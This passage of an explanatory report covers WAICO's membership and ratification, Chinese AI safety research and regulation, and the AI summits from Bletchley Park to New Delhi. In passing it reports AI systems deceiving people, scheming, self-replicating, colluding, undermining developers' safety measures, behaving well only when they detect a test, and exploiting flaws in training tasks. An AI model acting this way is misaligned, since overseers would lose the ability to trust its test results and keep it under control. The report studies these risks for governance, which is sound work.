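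### Signatures, ratifications and entry into force

Press reports give WAICO 29, 38 or about 50 members. Twenty-nine states signed the agreement on 16 July. That figure was out of date by the end of the month, but The Business Times still used it after 26 September, and Tatar-inform used it in its report on Russia's approval of the agreement.

Guo Jiakun, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson, told reporters on 9 November that 38 countries had become founding members, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai. He did not list them. The 29 original signatories and the eight that signed on 30 and 31 July make 37, so one more must have signed by 9 November.

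Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, gave the highest number, telling his country's Senate in late October that about 50 countries had joined, according to the Syrian state news agency SANA. He may have included states that had only expressed interest or sent someone to the ceremony. China's figure is safer to use because it came later and because China is the treaty's depositary, the government that keeps the original text and receives formal notices from the other signatories. China would also have good reason to announce 50 members if it had them.

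None of these figures is the number of states that the agreement already binds. A signature alone does not usually bind a state. Its government must still obtain any approval its own law requires and then notify the depositary that it consents to be bound. States call this second step ratification, acceptance or approval, and the legal effect is the same. The treaty enters into force when the number of states it specifies have taken this step, or when another condition it sets is met. China calls all the signatories "founding members", but that title does not show that a state has taken the second step.

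China was the first of the 38 to approve the agreement (EconoTimes, *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement*, 2026). The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, which exercises most of the legislature's powers between its yearly sessions, approved it on 6 November. The committee's decision is a single sentence and adds no conditions or interpretation.

Russia followed within two weeks. The broadcaster Vesti reported on 18 November that Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin had signed a decree accepting the agreement. The decree instructs the Russian Foreign Ministry to notify the Chinese government.

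Klerk gives 26 November as both the day the WAICO agreement enters into force and the day Russia's decree No. 1532 took effect. The second is much more likely, because many Russian government decrees take effect a week after publication, which fits the date of Vesti's report. One government's decree also cannot bring a treaty among 38 states into force, unless Russia's acceptance was the last one needed. Klerk's date is therefore weak evidence that WAICO's founding treaty had entered into force by early December.

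Chinese officials' own language also suggests that WAICO was still incomplete. In July Xi announced that it had come into being, but on 9 November Guo spoke of advancing its preparation (*choujian*, 筹建) and getting it to operate as an actual institution. Xi's announcement marked a political founding, and the legal and practical work continued afterwards.

### The first meetings

China's NDRC and Foreign Ministry convened the signatories in Shanghai on 17 July, the day after the ceremony. Zhang reports that the Chinese side presented the country's experience with AI and suggested areas for cooperation. The other delegates described what they hoped WAICO would be, how it might operate and which fields it should cover. The founding treaty they had just signed probably left much of this open. Russia's Foreign Ministry gave the same impression in a statement carried by the news site Rambler, which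 promised to help improve the organisation's working mechanisms so that they reflect every member's interests.

Representatives of member states met again in Beijing in November. Tehran Times calls this WAICO's "first summit", but it was probably a working meeting, since the two Iranian speakers the paper names were officials, one from the vice-presidency for science and one from the Foreign Ministry.

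Iran proposed that WAICO set up a department for AI ethics. Emadoddin Fatemizadeh, the official from the vice-presidency, argued that AI can have civilian and military uses, so governments must balance technical progress, ethics and deployment. He said some members had received the idea well, but this does not mean WAICO has adopted it. A permanent department would give WAICO staff, and possibly a budget, for ethics work, but it might not cover the technical safety of advanced models.

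The other Iranian speaker, Mohammad Reza Ghaebi, raised two disputes at the meeting. He demanded fair and affordable access to AI models and computing power, and criticised "unilateral coercive measures", the phrase China used against sanctions in its 2023 Initiative. He also asked governments to counter the military use of AI, and claimed that the United States and Israel had used it in their war against Iran in a way that led to the deaths of 168 pupils at a school in the town of Minab. Tehran Times gives no evidence for AI's role in the deaths. China has kept military AI out of its Shanghai texts, and it is not among WAICO's reported functions. Members can evidently raise it anyway, and if they often do, the organisation will be less attractive to governments that want to avoid taking sides.

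Dar told Pakistan's Senate that the governing body would probably hold its first meeting in mid-December. Members could then settle practical matters left open at the November session, such as Iran's proposal. They may also have to choose among offers to host offices outside China, since President Tokayev has proposed Kazakhstan for the Central Asian office.

### Representation and the United Nations

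Supporters see WAICO mainly as a way to bring poorer countries into AI governance. A commentary of 15 November in the state newspaper Economic Daily argues that AI has moved well ahead of the rules, that governance is fragmented, and that developing countries are badly under-represented. It adds that the members must not delay and that China set an example by ratifying quickly.

Guterres supported this argument. He attended the signing and called WAICO a "natural development" of China's 2023 Initiative. According to Xinhua, he also said that a handful of countries or companies cannot govern AI and that "every nation needs a seat at the table". His presence mattered a great deal to China, which presents the UN as the centre of global governance.

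The endorsement is less clear on the relationship between the two organisations. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026), citing Caixin, describes WAICO as an attempt to shape technology governance outside the UN system. All WAICO's members already have a seat at the UN, which began its own dialogue on AI in 2026. Another forum could add to the fragmentation that Economic Daily complains about, especially if small foreign ministries have to divide their few AI specialists between Shanghai, Geneva and New York.

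Russia's Foreign Ministry has answered this objection by saying that WAICO should treat the UN as the central platform for discussing AI and support the negotiations there. Members could do this by preparing joint proposals for the UN or testing the kinds of help that UN resolutions recommend. If they instead adopt separate standards and ask other states to follow them, the critics' description of WAICO will be the more accurate one.

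Guterres's remark about a handful of countries also points to a limit on the influence WAICO can give its members. The companies with the strongest models are mostly American, and the organisation has no means of influencing them. Its members do have regular access to the government of China, where companies have the next strongest models. They could use that access to ask for better safety information about the Chinese models they run, for example, or for guaranteed access to later versions. If China made a concession it had not already offered on its own, that would be a good sign that members have a real say.

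### A channel for Chinese technology and standards

A less favourable view is that WAICO mainly helps China to spread its technology. Much of its design fits this view. China proposed the organisation, hosts it and keeps its treaty. The NDRC, which helped to run the first meeting, also issued the July 2026 action plan that Trivium China read as a to-do list for WAICO. Two of WAICO's functions are open source and interoperability, where China already has popular models and draft standards to offer.

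The standards for AI agents could become an early test. If WAICO adopted the Chinese draft with few changes, suppliers outside China would have to adapt to it. Members could still benefit, because a common standard makes it easier to switch suppliers. How much they benefited would depend on whether suppliers outside China could meet the standard on equal terms.

Other members have commercial aims too. According to New Day, Dmitry Grigorenko, the Russian deputy prime minister responsible for AI, expects WAICO to help promote Russian technology in foreign markets. Along with his offer of a regional office, Tokayev proposed a "digital bridge" to China. Cambodia's Hun Manet called for practical results such as wider access to advanced models and computing power. Governments like his have a reason to join if WAICO gives them a channel for Chinese technology.

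What WAICO members receive will depend partly on the export licences that China proposed in October for its most powerful models. China could give members easier terms, which would make membership valuable but also make access a reward for joining. If it treats members like everyone else, the promised technology sharing will mostly cover models below the frontier.

### Influence without authority

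The Business Times argues that WAICO does not need authority to shape how the world uses AI, and that it is a mistake to dismiss its founding as theatre, as some Western observers are tempted to do. The argument is plausible, and the history of technical standards supports it. Manufacturers follow many voluntary standards because their products would otherwise not work with anyone else's. Officials who learn to buy, test and manage one set of AI systems may also keep choosing similar ones, though no treaty obliges them to.

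This kind of influence depends on WAICO delivering something its members want. So far, China has made its firmest promises in its own name, including the 5,000 training places Xi announced in July, and it could keep all of them without WAICO. The organisation would add something if it let recipients choose the courses, brought in teachers and equipment from several countries, or published results that outsiders could check.

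The sceptics have a stronger case on AI safety. Countries may adopt a common plug or file format because it makes trade easier, but a developer has less reason to adopt a safety test that might delay its product. Voluntary alignment of standards is therefore better suited to spreading AI than to restraining it. WAICO could still make safety tests more common if member governments required them for the AI systems they buy, since companies that refused would lose sales. Such a requirement would come from national law, and the largest developers it affected would be Chinese.

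## Safety work by scientists, companies and regulators in China

Chinese researchers have written some of the safety tests that national laws could require. They present much of this work at WAIC, where they meet foreign specialists and Chinese officials. By late 2026, official standards included some of their ideas, but China's binding AI rules still dealt mainly with content, labelling and user protection.

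### The safety forums at WAIC

At the 2024 conference, Concordia AI hosted a Frontier AI Safety and Governance Forum. Experts at the forum included Yoshua Bengio and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the technology company Baidu (Concordia AI, 2024). At the same conference, Zhou Bowen, director of the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory, presented his "45-degree law", the principle that AI safety should advance in proportion to AI capability. He also suggested yellow lines as warnings and red lines as limits, and his laboratory later built both into a framework for testing models.

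Concordia AI counted 16 forums on safety and governance in 2025, only one more than the year before, but the subject gained a place in the main programme. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) ran a three-hour plenary session with Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and the American computer scientist David Patterson. Yu Xiaohui warned there that people could misuse advanced AI for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. His warning matters because he heads the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research body under MIIT that evaluates models and helps to write standards.

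Concordia AI also co-hosted a closed workshop on early warning and crisis coordination that year, with the Carnegie Endowment, two Oxford groups and two Tsinghua University institutes. Participants agreed not to attribute remarks to speakers, so the workshop's effects are hard to trace.

At the 2026 forum, participants including Bengio, Zhou and the American sociologist Alondra Nelson discussed open weights and recursive self-improvement. Concordia AI launched a new version of its model-risk monitoring platform during the conference, and ran a workshop on open-weight models with FAR.AI, an American safety research group. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua WAIC 2026 From Consensus to Action* (2026) reports more than 300 participants at the university's own governance forum, which a UN University hub helped organise. Brian Tse, Concordia AI's head, told Sixth Tone, a Shanghai news site, that he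 was hearing more discussion in China of cybersecurity and protecting critical infrastructure.

Concordia AI organises some of these events and is also the main English-language source on them, so it has an interest in showing that they matter. However, it does report weak results, writing that the 2025 ministerial meeting had no immediate outputs.

### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are meetings where Chinese and Western scientists draft joint statements about severe risks from AI. Bengio, Zhang Ya-Qin, the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, started the series in October 2023. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) lists five dialogues, in Oxford, Beijing, Venice, Shanghai and London.

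At the Beijing dialogue in March 2024, the scientists proposed red lines for how AI systems behave. Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI 'Red Lines'* reports two of them: no system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help, and no system should act to unduly increase its power and influence. In Venice later that year, the participants called AI safety a "global public good".

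The Shanghai dialogue ended on 25 July 2025, the day before WAIC opened. In its statement, the "Shanghai Consensus", the signatories warned of growing evidence that future AI systems may deceive people and escape their control. They wrote that some existing systems were already able and inclined to undermine their developers' safety measures, whereas earlier statements had placed such risks largely in the future. They called for developers of frontier models to provide assurance that their systems are safe, for global agreement on red lines for AI behaviour that outsiders can verify, and for investment in AI that is safe by design rather than through safeguards added afterwards.

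The signatories included Hinton, Bengio and Yao; Xue Lan, who heads Tsinghua's AI governance institute; Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister; Zhu Yibo, a co-founder of the Chinese developer Stepfun; and Dan Hendrycks, who advises the American company xAI. Some of them therefore had access to governments and companies, but their signatures did not commit those governments or companies to anything.

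The London Declaration, from the spring of 2026, is mainly about misuse. Its signatories predicted that, within a year, people with little technical skill would gain some cyber attack capabilities that only states have had. They expected biological misuse to follow. They asked states to recognise this as a common threat, protect critical infrastructure, strengthen the safeguards on frontier models and build capacity to evaluate them.

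Several of these concerns reappear in the official texts of July 2026. The chair's statement warns of threats to power, finance and other critical systems, and calls for leading companies to add guardrails. Xi spoke of measures against loss of control. The scientists' most demanding requests are missing or appear in much weaker form. The statement does not require companies to prove that a model is safe before release. It calls for limits on what AI agents may do, but sets no red lines that an outsider could verify.

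The resemblance between the official texts and the scientists' statements is only weak evidence of influence. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), an American research institute's collection of official Chinese statements, goes back to the Global AI Governance Initiative. China issued the Initiative, which demanded human control, in the same month as the first dialogue. The 2025 Action Plan, which also promised more safety research, came out one day after the Shanghai meeting, too soon to have borrowed from it. Officials and scientists may have drawn on the same earlier debates, and some of the scientists advise officials directly.

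### A framework for testing frontier models

The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published the first version of their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework at WAIC 2025. It guides developers of general-purpose models through finding, measuring and reducing severe risks. It covers seven areas:

- cyber attacks;
- biological and chemical dangers;
- persuasion and manipulation;
- AI research and development without human control;
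- strategic deception and scheming, in which a model hides its aims;
- self-replication, in which a model copies itself to other machines;
- collusion between AI systems.

Red lines mark outcomes that the two organisations consider unacceptable, and yellow lines give early warning. Together they create three zones. A developer may deploy a model in the green zone with continued monitoring. In the yellow zone the developer should strengthen safeguards and restrict deployment, and in the red zone it should suspend deployment or development.

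The accompanying evaluation, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), covered 18 models. None crossed a red line, and none reached the yellow zone for cyber attacks or uncontrolled AI research. Most reached the yellow zone for persuasion, and some reasoning models reached it for self-replication or deception. For biological and chemical risks, the researchers could not rule out that most models belonged in the yellow zone. This does not show that the models could help someone make a weapon, because a model can answer expert questions and still be of little use in a laboratory.

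Version 1.5 of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) followed in February. It has harder tests in five areas: cyber attacks, persuasion, deception, uncontrolled AI research and self-replication. It adds 17 difficult scenarios to the cyber tests. The researchers also tested a defence in which one AI system attacks a program while another repairs the weaknesses it finds.

The two organisations have since released version 2.0 of the framework. Its red lines cover cyber attacks, biological threats, large-scale manipulation and loss of control, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026).

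More recent data come from Concordia AI's monitoring platform, which rates models with a risk index that combines dangerous capability with the strength of safeguards. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, which presents the platform's first findings, reports that the highest risk score had risen over the previous year by 31% for cyber attacks, 38% for biological risks, 17% for chemical risks and 50% for loss of control. OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models had consistently low risk scores. The scores of the Chinese model families DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax rose sharply at first and then fell in some areas.

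In May 2026 Concordia AI found that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control was not. By August the risk scores on its testing platform had risen severalfold, and several models had crossed a key threshold. The platform had just moved to version 2.0, so changes to the tests may explain some of the increase. Even so, the reassuring results of July 2025 are not a reliable basis for judging the models of late 2026.

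### The China AI Safety and Development Association

CnAISDA, China's nearest equivalent to a national AI safety institute, first appeared publicly at the AI summit in Paris in February 2025. At WAIC that July, Huo Fupeng, who directs a centre under the NDRC, said its member institutions had founded it "with the support of the government". According to Concordia AI, this was the first time an official had publicly confirmed the government's support.

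In a 2025 analysis for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, Singer, Elmgren and Guest concluded that the government probably backed the association mainly to gain a place in international discussions. They saw a tension between that role and the leadership's immediate priority, economic growth through AI. They proposed the 2025 conference as an early test of how seriously China's leaders took the association. The result was mixed, because CnAISDA got its plenary but the two officials who spoke there were an executive vice mayor and the head of an NDRC centre rather than national leaders.

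At that plenary, CnAISDA presented a revised set of voluntary safety commitments for Chinese companies. Seventeen companies had signed the original in December 2024, seven months after the AI summit in Seoul, where developers from several countries made similar promises. Five more, including the phone maker Honor and the telecoms company ZTE, brought the total to 22. The signatories promise to maintain safety teams, test their models, protect data and infrastructure, and be open about how their models work. The sixth commitment now includes preventing risks in "frontier fields" and doing more to assess misuse in high-risk settings, but does not define either term. The seventh, on taking part in international discussions, is new.

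CAICT also collected 43 examples of how companies carry out the commitments, but Concordia AI found them too generic to show what any single company does. Signing is therefore evidence that a company accepts safety as part of its public role, but not that it has tested a model for a particular danger.

### What Chinese companies publish

A frontier safety policy describes which dangerous capabilities an AI developer tests for and what it will do if a model has them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, lists twelve developers with such a policy. None is from mainland China, though the list includes companies from outside the United States, such as South Korea's Naver and G42 of the United Arab Emirates.

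Z.ai has since gone further than METR's list suggests. When it announced its GLM-5.3 model in August 2026, it acknowledged that it could not control how people modified the published weights, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports. In November, Z.ai and Concordia AI published a framework for open-weight models. In it, Tse and colleagues adapt safeguards that depend on a developer being able to monitor users or withdraw a model. They also call for lower warning thresholds for open models. They leave out the risk of loss of control because they see no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it worse.

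Under the framework, a developer should consider where people will run a model, who might misuse it, and how well society could withstand an attack, as well as what the model can do. The ability to find software flaws, for example, is more dangerous when hospitals are slow to repair their systems. The framework is guidance for all developers, so outsiders cannot judge Z.ai's own practice until the company applies it to a model and publishes the result.

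Other companies have disclosed smaller parts of their safety work. Z.ai and MiniMax discussed AI safety in their stock market listing documents, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #25*. Concordia AI also reported in October on a new safety department at ByteDance and on how DeepSeek deals with agents that exploit flaws in their own training tasks. None of these disclosures amounts to regular publication of tests for severe risks.

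Outside assessments have also found gaps. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a major state-affiliated think tank found that most of the coding models it tested lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyber attacks. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, gave DeepSeek a failing grade in its assessment of AI companies, *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*. xAI and the French company Mistral also failed, so nationality alone does not explain poor results.

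### What regulators require

China's main binding rules on generative AI date from 2023. They require companies to register and test public services that could influence opinion. The required tests largely cover forbidden content, so a model could pass them all and still be good at planning a cyber attack. The rules also exempt models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public in China, so they do little about dangers that arise inside a laboratory. Since 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content.

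China addresses severe AI risks mainly in advisory texts. The standards committee TC260 published its *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) to carry out the Global AI Governance Initiative. A second version followed in September 2025. According to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, the new version classifies risks more finely and adds a principle of grading them, so that precautions can match the danger.

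In another commentary for the Carnegie Endowment (2025), Sheehan and Singer found it significant that TC260 now warned that open models could help criminals train malicious ones. But the committee's remedy was only to "strengthen" the assessment of how flaws spread from one model to others. Sheehan and Singer also noted the committee's fuller discussion of job losses.

TC260 released version 3.0 in September 2026, shortly before a meeting between Xi and Trump. The committee had published both earlier versions in September too, so the timing is weak evidence of a gesture towards the United States. In September 2026, Concordia AI also reported that China's AI regulator had drawn attention to loss of control and to the combination of AI and biology.

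The government issued guidelines for AI agents in May 2026, and TC260 later published a 90-page study of the agents' risks. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* covers the study and new binding rules for AI companions, which are chatbots that simulate a personal relationship. The rules bar companies from offering minors a virtual partner or family member. The final version omits some draft requirements that companies would have struggled to meet on a large scale.

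The table separates the main domestic texts by legal force and by the harm they address.

| Text | Force | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI rules (2023) | Binding | Forbidden content, discrimination, privacy |
| Labelling rules (2025) | Binding | Deception by AI-generated content |
| AI companion rules (2026) | Binding | Emotional dependence, manipulation, harm to minors |
| TC260's emergency response guidelines (2025) | Advisory | Content, data and cyber incidents |
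| AI Safety Governance Framework (2024, 2025, 2026) | Advisory | A wide range, including criminal misuse and loss of control |
| TC260's study of agents (2026) | Research | Failures of autonomous agents and attacks on them |

None of the binding rules in the table requires a developer to test whether a model can evade shutdown or help make a biological weapon. The revision of the Cybersecurity Law added no duties for AI developers, as Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* explains.

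A regulator that already registers models and demands test results could use the same system to ask about weapons or deception. But years of looking for forbidden speech do not teach officials how to judge such tests.

### Influence on policy or display for foreign guests

The best evidence that this work influences policy is Zhou Bowen's career. He presented his 45-degree law at WAIC in 2024, and a year later Huo of the NDRC praised it as a leading Chinese idea on frontier safety. By March 2026 Zhou was chairing TC260's new working group on AI safety, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. His deputies come from state bodies, including CAICT and a research institute of the police ministry. At the first meeting he called for efforts to anticipate frontier risks and for countries to explore recognising one another's evaluations. Days later TC260 made agent safety and guardrails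 priorities for the year. Zhou therefore helps write official standards, which suggests that the safety work is more than a display for foreigners.

Some evidence also supports the sceptical view. Yicai Global's *AI's Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says* reports that Andrew Yao himself promoted Shanghai as a centre for AI safety that could attract overseas experts. When Hinton met Shanghai's Party secretary and a vice minister of science in 2025, the official accounts emphasised cooperation and did not specify which risks were discussed. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argues that many academic debates in China have little effect on policy, and that the CAC prefers yearly updates of TC260's framework to new binding law. China Media Project adds that the Party's political goals limit what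 companies and scientists can do.

The state also influences the scientists. Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues (2025) wrote *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* for the World Internet Conference, another Chinese forum, with contributors from Alibaba, Tencent and MiniMax. They take loss of control seriously, but also criticise export controls and use Xi's phrase about a "community with a shared future". A reader cannot tell whether scientists who write this way are stating their own opinions or saying what is needed to get official attention.

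A government that wants a say in international safety discussions needs scientists whom foreigners respect, and this can gain those scientists a hearing at home. So far the result has been standards and official warnings, but few requirements that would delay a model or cost its developer much. The state-affiliated think tank that tested coding models ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it thought the danger unlikely in the near term. In May 2026 a speaker in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* said that AI safety had risen much higher on the Chinese government's agenda, largely because the technology had advanced. The speaker added that groups inside China that raised the subject had also gained some attention from the leaders, who had not yet decided what they thought of it.

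## The AI summits from Bletchley Park to New Delhi

Chinese scientists and officials also discuss AI safety at a series of summits that other governments host. Britain held the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and the next three took place in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. China and the United States both endorsed the main declarations at Bletchley Park and New Delhi. Only the United States endorsed the one in Seoul, and only China endorsed the one in Paris.

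The first two summits were mostly about severe risks from the most capable models. The hosts in Paris and New Delhi gave more attention to spreading AI and sharing its benefits, which China had stressed since 2023. The summits also produced company promises, a scientific report and a network of government testing institutes.

### What the governments agreed

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, through deliberate misuse or because a model does not do what people intend. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union endorsed it, including China and the United States. China endorsed this warning about control problems more than two and a half years before Xi spoke publicly of losing control of AI. The governments promised to build a shared scientific understanding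 of the risks and to write their own risk-based policies. They encouraged developers to test models and be open about their plans, but required nothing of them.

On the second day a smaller group discussed safety testing. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries and the EU, along with companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but not China or any Chinese company. The same ten countries and the EU agreed to the leaders' texts in Seoul six months later. The practical work on testing therefore began without China, even though China had accepted the warning behind it.

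Britain and South Korea co-hosted the Seoul summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. The leaders met by video on the first day and agreed on the Seoul Declaration, which treats innovation and inclusivity as goals alongside safety. The opening of the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) lists the United States but not China.

Ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed on a more specific statement the next day. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, they recognised that a model could pose severe risks if it helped non-state groups make or use chemical or biological weapons, or if it could evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself. They planned to develop shared thresholds for such risks and have proposals ready before the Paris summit.

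The ministers' list includes the United States but not China. The copy of the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications has the same names. Chinese representatives from government, universities and leading companies attended in person and joined the discussion on safety. The British government gave no reason in its announcement for China's absence from the list.

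The positions were reversed in Paris in February 2025, when China signed the summit statement but the United States and Britain did not. The Prime Minister of Canada (2025) lists 58 countries as signatories, along with the EU and the African Union Commission. Pineau, Kar-Gupta and MacAskill reported for Reuters that Washington gave no immediate explanation, and that a British spokesperson said the UK would only sign what was in its national interest.

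The Paris statement is mainly about access to AI, jobs, energy use and help for developing countries. Its short paragraph on safety praises the first two summits, notes the voluntary commitments made there and promises further work on transparency and on AI's risks to reliable information. It contains none of the thresholds that ministers had planned in Seoul.

China used the Paris summit to promote its own position. Chinese institutions held a side event on 11 February, which Gong (2025) described in the Chinese science newspaper article *AI an Inclusive Tool for Global Development*. Analysts told China Daily (2025) that the American refusal to sign had made Xi's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative more relevant. The signatories named that summer's World AI Conference as one of the next occasions to follow up on their commitments.

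China was not, however, a founding member of the main practical project announced in Paris, a platform to support "public interest" AI with, for example, data, computing power and technical help. A footnote in Digital Watch's *AI Action Summit* (2025) lists the nine founding members, which include France, India, Kenya and Nigeria.

India released the New Delhi Declaration on 21 February 2026, after its summit had closed. An Indian government release carried by ThePrint (2026) lists both the United States and China as endorsers. At that point, 86 countries and two international organisations had endorsed the text. IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) reports that Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined within three days.

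The New Delhi declaration has seven "pillars". One is secure and trusted AI, and the others cover access to AI resources, economic growth, science, social empowerment, skills and efficient systems. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reports that the declaration had no concrete commitments, only voluntary initiatives such as pooling research capabilities. Rival powers can easily accept a text that requires so little, so the return of the United States is weak evidence that it agreed with China about AI safety.

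| Text | Who endorsed it | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration (2023) | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes |
| Bletchley statement on safety testing (2023) | Ten countries, the EU and AI companies | No | Yes |
| Seoul Declaration (2024) | Ten countries and the EU | No | Yes |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement (2024) | 27 countries and the EU | No | Yes |
| Paris Statement (2025) | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | Yes | No |
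| New Delhi Declaration (2026) | 86 countries and two organisations, then three more countries | Yes | Yes |

### A summit agenda closer to China's

Much of the Paris statement resembles Chinese texts on AI governance. It favours open models "in compliance with countries frameworks", help for poorer countries to build their own AI capacity, and the UN's planned dialogue and scientific panel. It warns against market concentration, much as China's Initiative had objected to technological monopolies. It also covers only civilian uses of AI, as the Shanghai texts do in practice. In New Delhi, according to Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*, the signatories added respect for national sovereignty and said that all humanity should share AI's benefits fairly.

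China does not deserve most of the credit for this change. The Bletchley Declaration already had a passage on capacity-building, and the later hosts had their own reasons. France is home to Mistral, which publishes open-weight models. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026) reports that India wanted to present itself as a counterweight to both the United States and China, and describes the New Delhi summit as a decisive turn from theoretical hazards to spreading AI's benefits. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reports that many people there hoped to stop a few companies, Chinese as well as American, from keeping most of those benefits.

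In Paris, China also accepted language less typical of its own texts, including a call for AI to be "human rights based". American export controls, China's main grievance, appear in neither the Bletchley nor the Paris text.

The change of agenda made the summit statements less specific about safety. In Seoul, ministers had described particular capabilities that would make a model dangerous, but nine months later the Paris signatories mentioned none of them. China's own texts became more specific. By July 2026, the chair's statement in Shanghai discussed attacks on power and financial systems and the limits of AI agents, neither of which the Paris statement had discussed.

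### The company promises made in Seoul

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on the first day of the Seoul summit. According to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, each promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit, setting out how it measures severe risks from its most capable models. The framework would also define thresholds at which a risk becomes intolerable and explain how the company would stay below them. If safeguards could not keep the risk below a threshold, the company would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all".

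The promise to stop was unusually strong for a voluntary text, but the companies would set the thresholds themselves. A company could keep the promise by choosing a threshold its models were unlikely to reach. The companies did agree to take input from trusted outsiders, including their home governments "as appropriate".

Zhipu (now Z.ai) was the only Chinese developer among the first sixteen signatories. The Carnegie Endowment considered the absence of other Chinese developers a substantial weakness, since Zhipu ranked only third in China among suppliers of language models to businesses. Chinese specialists still welcomed the commitments. Zeng Yi, a Beijing researcher on AI ethics and safety, wanted companies to make their thresholds compatible and share their experience of risk assessment so they would not repeat each other's mistakes.

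Two more Chinese developers, MiniMax and 01.AI, signed in February 2025, just before the Paris summit. MLex (2025) reports that the American companies Nvidia and Magic joined at the same time, which brought the total to 20. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI have not signed.

Twelve of the 20 signatories had published a framework by December 2025, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Two others, IBM and Samsung, had published something narrower. The six that had published neither were the three Chinese signatories, Mistral, the American company Inflection AI and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates. Most signatories from outside China had therefore kept the promise, at least on paper.

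Z.ai still had no framework of its own when the Future of Life Institute published its *AI Safety Index* (2026) in July. The index urged the company to do more than follow government guidance, a strategy it called "complete passivity" for highly advanced AI. Z.ai's November framework with Concordia AI does not specify when the company would hold back one of its own models, which was its main promise in Seoul.

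### The International AI Safety Report

The British government announced at Bletchley that Yoshua Bengio would lead a report on the "state of the science". According to a ministerial statement to the UK Parliament, the report would bring together research on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI so that governments could start from a common understanding. It does not recommend policies, which makes it easier for governments with opposed policies to support it but also leaves them free to ignore its findings.

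An interim version of the International AI Safety Report came out before the Seoul summit, where ministers promised to support later editions. The first full report followed in January 2025. Chinese experts have been involved from the start, although China did not sign the Seoul promise. For the first full edition, Zeng Yi sat on the advisory panel as China's nominee, and Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, two founders of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, were among the senior advisers.

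More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition of the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio's team published on 3 February 2026, two weeks before the New Delhi summit. They found that leading models had improved greatly at mathematics, programming and working on their own, but still failed at some simpler tasks. Models had also become better at telling a test from real use. This makes safety tests much less reliable, because a model that behaves well only when it detects a test could pass and still be dangerous after release. Several developers had added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help a novice make a biological weapon.

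China was among about 30 countries and international organisations that backed the 2026 edition. The United States backed the first edition but not this one. The report is therefore one of the few summit products in which China now takes part more fully than the United States.

A yearly report also goes out of date quickly. Anthropic's Mythos model found thousands of previously unknown software flaws in the first half of 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, and the company made it public only after the report was out. Bengio's team had begun issuing shorter updates between editions in late 2025, which helps.

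### The network of safety institutes

Britain set up the first government AI safety institute around the time of the Bletchley summit, to test advanced models and research their risks. The United States, Japan and Singapore soon did the same. In the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), the ten countries and the EU that had agreed to the leaders' declaration said they would coordinate this work.

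The network first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Germany and Italy had agreed to the founding statement but were not separate members, and Kenya joined without having agreed to it.

The members have run several joint tests, mainly to find out whether different institutes get the same result from the same model. Consistent results are hard to get because small changes in the instructions, settings or scoring can change the outcome. One exercise tested models in ten languages, including Mandarin and Cantonese, since a safeguard that works in English may fail in another language. A later exercise, in 2025, tested AI agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyber attacks.

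In December 2025 the members renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping "safety" from the name as the British and American institutes had already done. The new name describes the joint tests well, but it also suits governments that no longer want to present this work mainly as protection against severe risks.

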